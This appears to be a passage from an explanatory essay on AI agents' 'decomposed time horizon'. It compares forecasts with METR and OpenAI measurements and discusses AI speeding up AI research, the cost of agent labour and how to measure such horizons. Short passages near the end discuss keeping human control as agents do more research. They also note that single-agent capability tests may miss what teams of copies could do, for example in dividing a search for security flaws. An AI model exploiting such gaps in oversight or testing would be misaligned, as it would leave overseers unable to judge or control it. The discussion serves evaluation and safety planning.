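The commenter thought T might be quite short for these projects, since people with only a few days each could fix one failing test at a time. Temporary staff might have worked this way in the compiler's early stages. A huge team of such people would make many mistakes in whatever the tests did not cover and would write code that was hard to maintain, and agents' programs have much the same faults. On this view, the agents' horizon was closer to a few days or a week than to months or a year.

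Greenblatt thought this reasonably likely, but pointed out that he had not meant unlimited budgets. He had in mind an AI that costs between 1% and 100% of what a person would cost for the same task. He then made the commenter's idea more exact. An AI has a decomposed time horizon of T if it has a 50% chance of matching a team of people who are each replaced after time T. The team's total working time is also limited. If H is the number of hours the project normally takes and W(T) is the number the team uses, then

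W(T) ≤ 100 · H

The limit of about 100 rules out brute force. Without the limit, people who each stayed for an hour could finish a program by making random changes until every test passed, just as an unlimited supply of thieves could open Simon's safe without hearing a click. We would learn nothing from their success about how much a worker has to understand.

The human team is only a standard of comparison for the AI. Nobody would pay for 100 times the normal labour, and the AI may cost less than one employee.

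### A year-long project with a horizon of under three days

Suppose a railway wants to replace the old program that draws up its timetables. One engineer would need 2,000 hours, or about a year, to do it. The railway still has the old program and several thousand tests. If teams of agents finish half of all projects of this size and type, their ordinary 50% horizon is a year.

Now suppose that people do the work in short stays. Each newcomer spends 20 hours learning enough to make a safe change, then works at half the speed of the permanent engineer. Someone who stays for T hours therefore contributes (T − 20)/2 hours of progress, and the whole team uses

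W(T) = 4,000 · T / (T − 20)

| Length of stay | People needed | Total hours | Multiple of normal labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 29 | 4,600 | 2.3 |
| 40 hours (one week) | 200 | 8,000 | 4 |
| 24 hours (three days) | 1,000 | 24,000 | 12 |
| 21 hours | 4,000 | 84,000 | 42 |
| 20 hours or less | No number is enough | – | – |

The team reaches the limit of 100 when each person stays for 20.4 hours. If its program is about as good as the agents', the team's decomposed horizon is roughly two and a half working days, although its ordinary horizon is a year.

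The exact limit makes little difference here, since lowering it from 100 to 12 lengthens the decomposed horizon only from 20.4 hours to 24. The time a newcomer needs before being of any use matters much more. If the program were so entangled that a newcomer needed 1,000 hours, agents that finished it would have a decomposed horizon of about six months.

The definition also does not account for calendar time. If the thousand people in the three-day row worked one after another, they would need about 12 years. If they worked twenty at a time, they could finish in a little over seven months, provided their changes did not conflict.

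### Long horizons or divisible work?

Greenblatt and the commenter explain the same successes differently. Greenblatt stresses that the work was easy to check. Developers can train models on tasks that can be scored automatically, and agents can then keep testing and improving their own work as they go. An agent that always noticed and repaired its mistakes could handle a task of any length, so Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon on such tasks to come more easily than the last.

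The commenter thinks the main reason is that the work was easy to divide. If so, further training on automatically scored tasks should bring less impressive results on work that a crowd of newcomers could not divide among themselves.

The compiler and similar projects were easy both to check and to divide, so they fit either explanation. Work with only one of these properties would distinguish between the explanations.

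| Kind of work | Example | Prediction if easy checking explains the successes | Prediction if easy division explains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check and divide | Rebuilding a program from its tests | Agents finish very long projects | Agents finish very long projects |
| Easy to check, hard to divide | Making a program safe for many processes to use at once | Agents still finish long projects | Agents stall after a few days' worth of work |
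| Hard to check, easy to divide | Writing separate entries for an encyclopedia | Unnoticed errors limit what agents can finish | Agents write a thousand entries about as well as ten |
| Hard to check and divide | Developing a new scientific theory | Agents do poorly | Agents do poorly |

The best evidence so far comes from the compiler. The agents could easily check their work on the Linux kernel, because the kernel either ran or did not, but they got stuck until the comparison with GCC let them divide the work. This favours the commenter's explanation, though it is a single episode with an old model.

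Greenblatt's agents also made little progress on an AI research task, even though its score was easy to measure. But the task may have been hard for other reasons, since it needed good ideas and involved improving something that people had already optimized heavily.

The two positions are closer than they appear in the table. Greenblatt limits his strongest claims to software that needs few new ideas, and agrees that programs with many algorithms or simultaneous processes are harder to build through small improvements. A fair test would use projects that are hard to divide but need no new ideas.

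### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimated that on March 1, 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. The estimate assumed a good scaffold and a budget close to the cost of a person. According to Redwood Research, the horizon on such work was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and could plausibly be well over 100 times as long. Greenblatt had previously expected it to be about four times as long.

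He predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on this work would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. This is a far larger difference than the constant-hazard model allows. With the same risk in every hour, the ratio between the two horizons would be

log(0.5) / log(0.9) ≈ 6.6

A 50% horizon of one working year is 250 times as long as a 90% horizon of one eight-hour day. One reader suggested that some tasks contain a trap, a part that needs judgement or an original idea and that the AI can't do however often it tries. Greenblatt broadly agreed. Task length doubles about eight times between a day and a year, while success falls 40 percentage points, from 90% to 50%. To explain that fall, the share of tasks with a trap would have to rise by only about five points with each doubling.

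Traps would also change what a manager should expect from dividing the work. If a year-long project had 250 one-day pieces, each with an independent 10% chance of failing for good, fewer than one project in 100 billion would succeed. Agents could finish half of such projects only if they recovered from most failures, or if the traps were concentrated in certain projects. In the second case, the manager would do better to find the difficult part early and give it to a person.

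### How the forecasts turned out

By early December 2026, nobody had published a measurement that could settle Greenblatt's forecast. Multiplying METR's 27 hours by his factor of 20 gives 540 hours, or about three months of work, and a factor of 100 gives about 16 months. Even two years would require a factor of about 150. The 50% forecast looks too high on the published evidence, unless the factor has grown well beyond his central estimate from the spring.

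Greenblatt's forecast of a short 90% horizon looks more plausible. If METR's 80% horizon is still about a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's curve puts the 90% horizon at roughly two hours. That estimate is for METR's tasks, though, and his forecast was about easier ones.

Cotra's forecasts for METR's own tasks are easier to check. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra expected the horizon to pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

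The 27 hours reported in November is close to the January forecast and about a quarter of the March one. METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is not exact. Cotra made the higher forecast partly because agents had just completed software projects that would take people months. Their success on these projects turned out to be a poor guide to METR's measure, as one would expect if that success depended largely on how well the work could be divided.

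### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed everyday research tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. One possible reason is that monitoring a run requires little background knowledge, whereas new serving code has to fit a large private system.

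A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. If they assign harder ones as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

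The difference is much larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when Naam compared each company's estimate with the extrapolation for its own model.

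However, an 80% horizon is sensitive to flawed tasks and to the curve used to estimate it. If more than a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible or badly described, no agent can succeed at 80% of them, even if every task is short. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives could double the 80% horizons of recent models and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

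Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a forecast of what an agent can do unaided in an office. It is weaker evidence against large teams of agents, because a team may check, retry and redivide its work. But the agents that built the compiler had unusually good tests, and most of OpenAI's research tasks probably lack tests that good.

### More agents and faster research

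The most important use of these forecasts is to predict when AI will speed up AI research itself. According to Greenblatt, a decomposed horizon of one week would matter much more for that speedup than an ordinary horizon of one week. With the decomposed horizon, an AI could finish projects much longer than a week, as long as the work could be divided among people who each stayed for a week.

AI may already be speeding up research a good deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because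 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much extra labour this would require. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

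R = √(L · C)

If C follows its old path, doubling R takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised the nine-fold estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, but such self-reports may be unreliable.

Cotra says the estimate is more like every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants because, as Cotra points out, a team of ten never gets ten times as much done as one person. Suppose that N workers in parallel are worth only √N workers in sequence. Matching one researcher who works ten times as fast would then take 100 ordinary workers, but only four agents that each worked five times as fast as a person, since 5 · √4 = 10. Agents' speed may therefore help research more than their number.

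Work that agents cannot do sets another limit. If they finished a share s of researchers' work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research labour would go

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. Speeding up half the work can at most double the pace, and a tenfold gain requires 90% of it. Redwood Research lists some parts of AI research that are easy to check, such as writing faster versions of precisely specified experiments, building internal tools, and testing prompts and scaffolds on a cheap benchmark. Greenblatt thought that most research at AI companies was not like this, and expected success on such tasks alone to bring only a moderate gain. If Cotra's estimate is about right, agents must now help with much more than the easily checked part. Otherwise the tenfold figure is too high.

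### What extra labour costs

Agents can be so much cheaper than people that a project costs less even when they need far more hours to finish it. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an agent costs $4, as in the compiler project. If an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a temporary worker's, agents are cheaper as long as the divided project takes less than 25 times the normal labour. In the railway's three-day row, the project takes 12 times the normal labour, so it would cost $96,000 with agents, compared with $200,000 for the permanent engineer.

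OpenAI's researchers already use AI on this scale. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At the compiler project's rate, this would pay for 25 agents working day and night, though newer models may cost more per hour. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

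Experiments are harder to multiply than agents. A thousand agents can each propose a change to how a model learns, but somebody has to choose the few worth testing in an expensive training run. Greenblatt thought that AI would need judgement as good as a top expert's to use such resources more efficiently than people do, and that this was probably at least several years away. Running more agents also uses computing power that the experiments might need.

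Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of the claim that extra labour would not help when computing power is short. The doubling does not settle whether the shortage will become serious later, or whether some improvements can only be found with larger training runs. Under the simple model, labour would have to grow 100-fold to make discovery ten times as fast with the same computing power.

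People are likely to stay involved for some time, even if agents work most of the hours. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". METR (2026) tested an unfinished version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though METR was not certain.

The commenter under Greenblatt's post drew a similar conclusion from short decomposed horizons. If agents succeed mainly because people have prepared and divided the work, AI research will need close human involvement until later in the process, and the danger from misaligned AI will probably arise later too. Greenblatt expected that people might supply the ideas while agents did months of work on their own. In that case, a company that wants to keep control would have to make sure its staff still understand the projects they direct.

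### Tests that use only one agent

Companies and regulators use capability tests to decide which precautions a model needs. A test that gives a model one context window and a modest budget may miss what a team of copies could do. For example, the search for security flaws is easy to divide, so its decomposed horizon is probably short, and a patient attacker could carry it out with a model whose ordinary horizon is short.

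How much a single-agent test misses depends on the task. Greenblatt thinks better scaffolds would make only a moderate difference on METR's tasks, where the models' own limitations matter more. He expects scaffolds to become important when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window. A team may therefore score about the same as one agent on hour-long tasks, and those scores may be a poor guide to what the team could do in a month.

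Testers could reduce this risk by giving one agent and a well-organized team of agents the same budget, then repeating the test with a larger one. If the team's success keeps rising with the budget while the single agent's levels off, the single agent's time horizon is too low to base precautions on. Testers should also include tasks that have no automatic checks. Otherwise, they may conclude that a team that can rebuild a large program from its tests is also ready to run a research project.

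### How to measure a decomposed horizon

No one has measured the decomposed horizon directly, but researchers could do so with 16 software projects. Each would take one person about 100 hours, nearly four times METR's longest reported horizon. Four projects would fall into each combination of easy or hard to check and easy or hard to divide. None should need ideas that a competent engineer would not already have.

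For each project, one engineer would do the whole job. Three other teams would do it in relays, with each engineer staying for 4, 12 or 36 hours, depending on the team, and not returning after leaving. Several teams of agents would attempt the same project with a fixed budget. Hidden tests would measure how well each program worked, and engineers who did not know who had written it would judge qualities the tests missed, such as how easy the code was to maintain. The decomposed horizon is the length of stay at which the agents' chance of doing at least as well as the human team falls to 50%.

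Under Greenblatt's limit of 100 times the normal labour, each relay team could use up to 10,000 hours, so 48 teams could cost $48 million at $100 an hour. A limit of five times the normal labour would reduce the total to about $2.6 million, including the engineers who work alone. With less labour available, each person would need to stay longer for the team to match the agents, so the smaller limit could only lengthen the measured horizon. If the horizon were still only a day or two, the full limit could not raise it.

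If the agents succeed because projects are easy to divide, their decomposed horizon should be similar for all four kinds of project, even though they finish far more of the divisible ones. If they succeed because projects are easy to check, the horizon should be much longer on projects that are easy to check but hard to divide than on projects that are hard to check and hard to divide.

A cheaper version would use only agents. The scaffold would replace each agent after a set amount of work, and the researchers would measure how much the success rate fell as that amount got smaller. This would show which projects a series of agents can share, but it would not express the result in human time.

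The full experiment should also record how long each person spends catching up on the notes. People read far more slowly than agents, so a relay with four-hour stays might fail only because nobody had finished reading. With that record, researchers could report the horizon with and without reading time.
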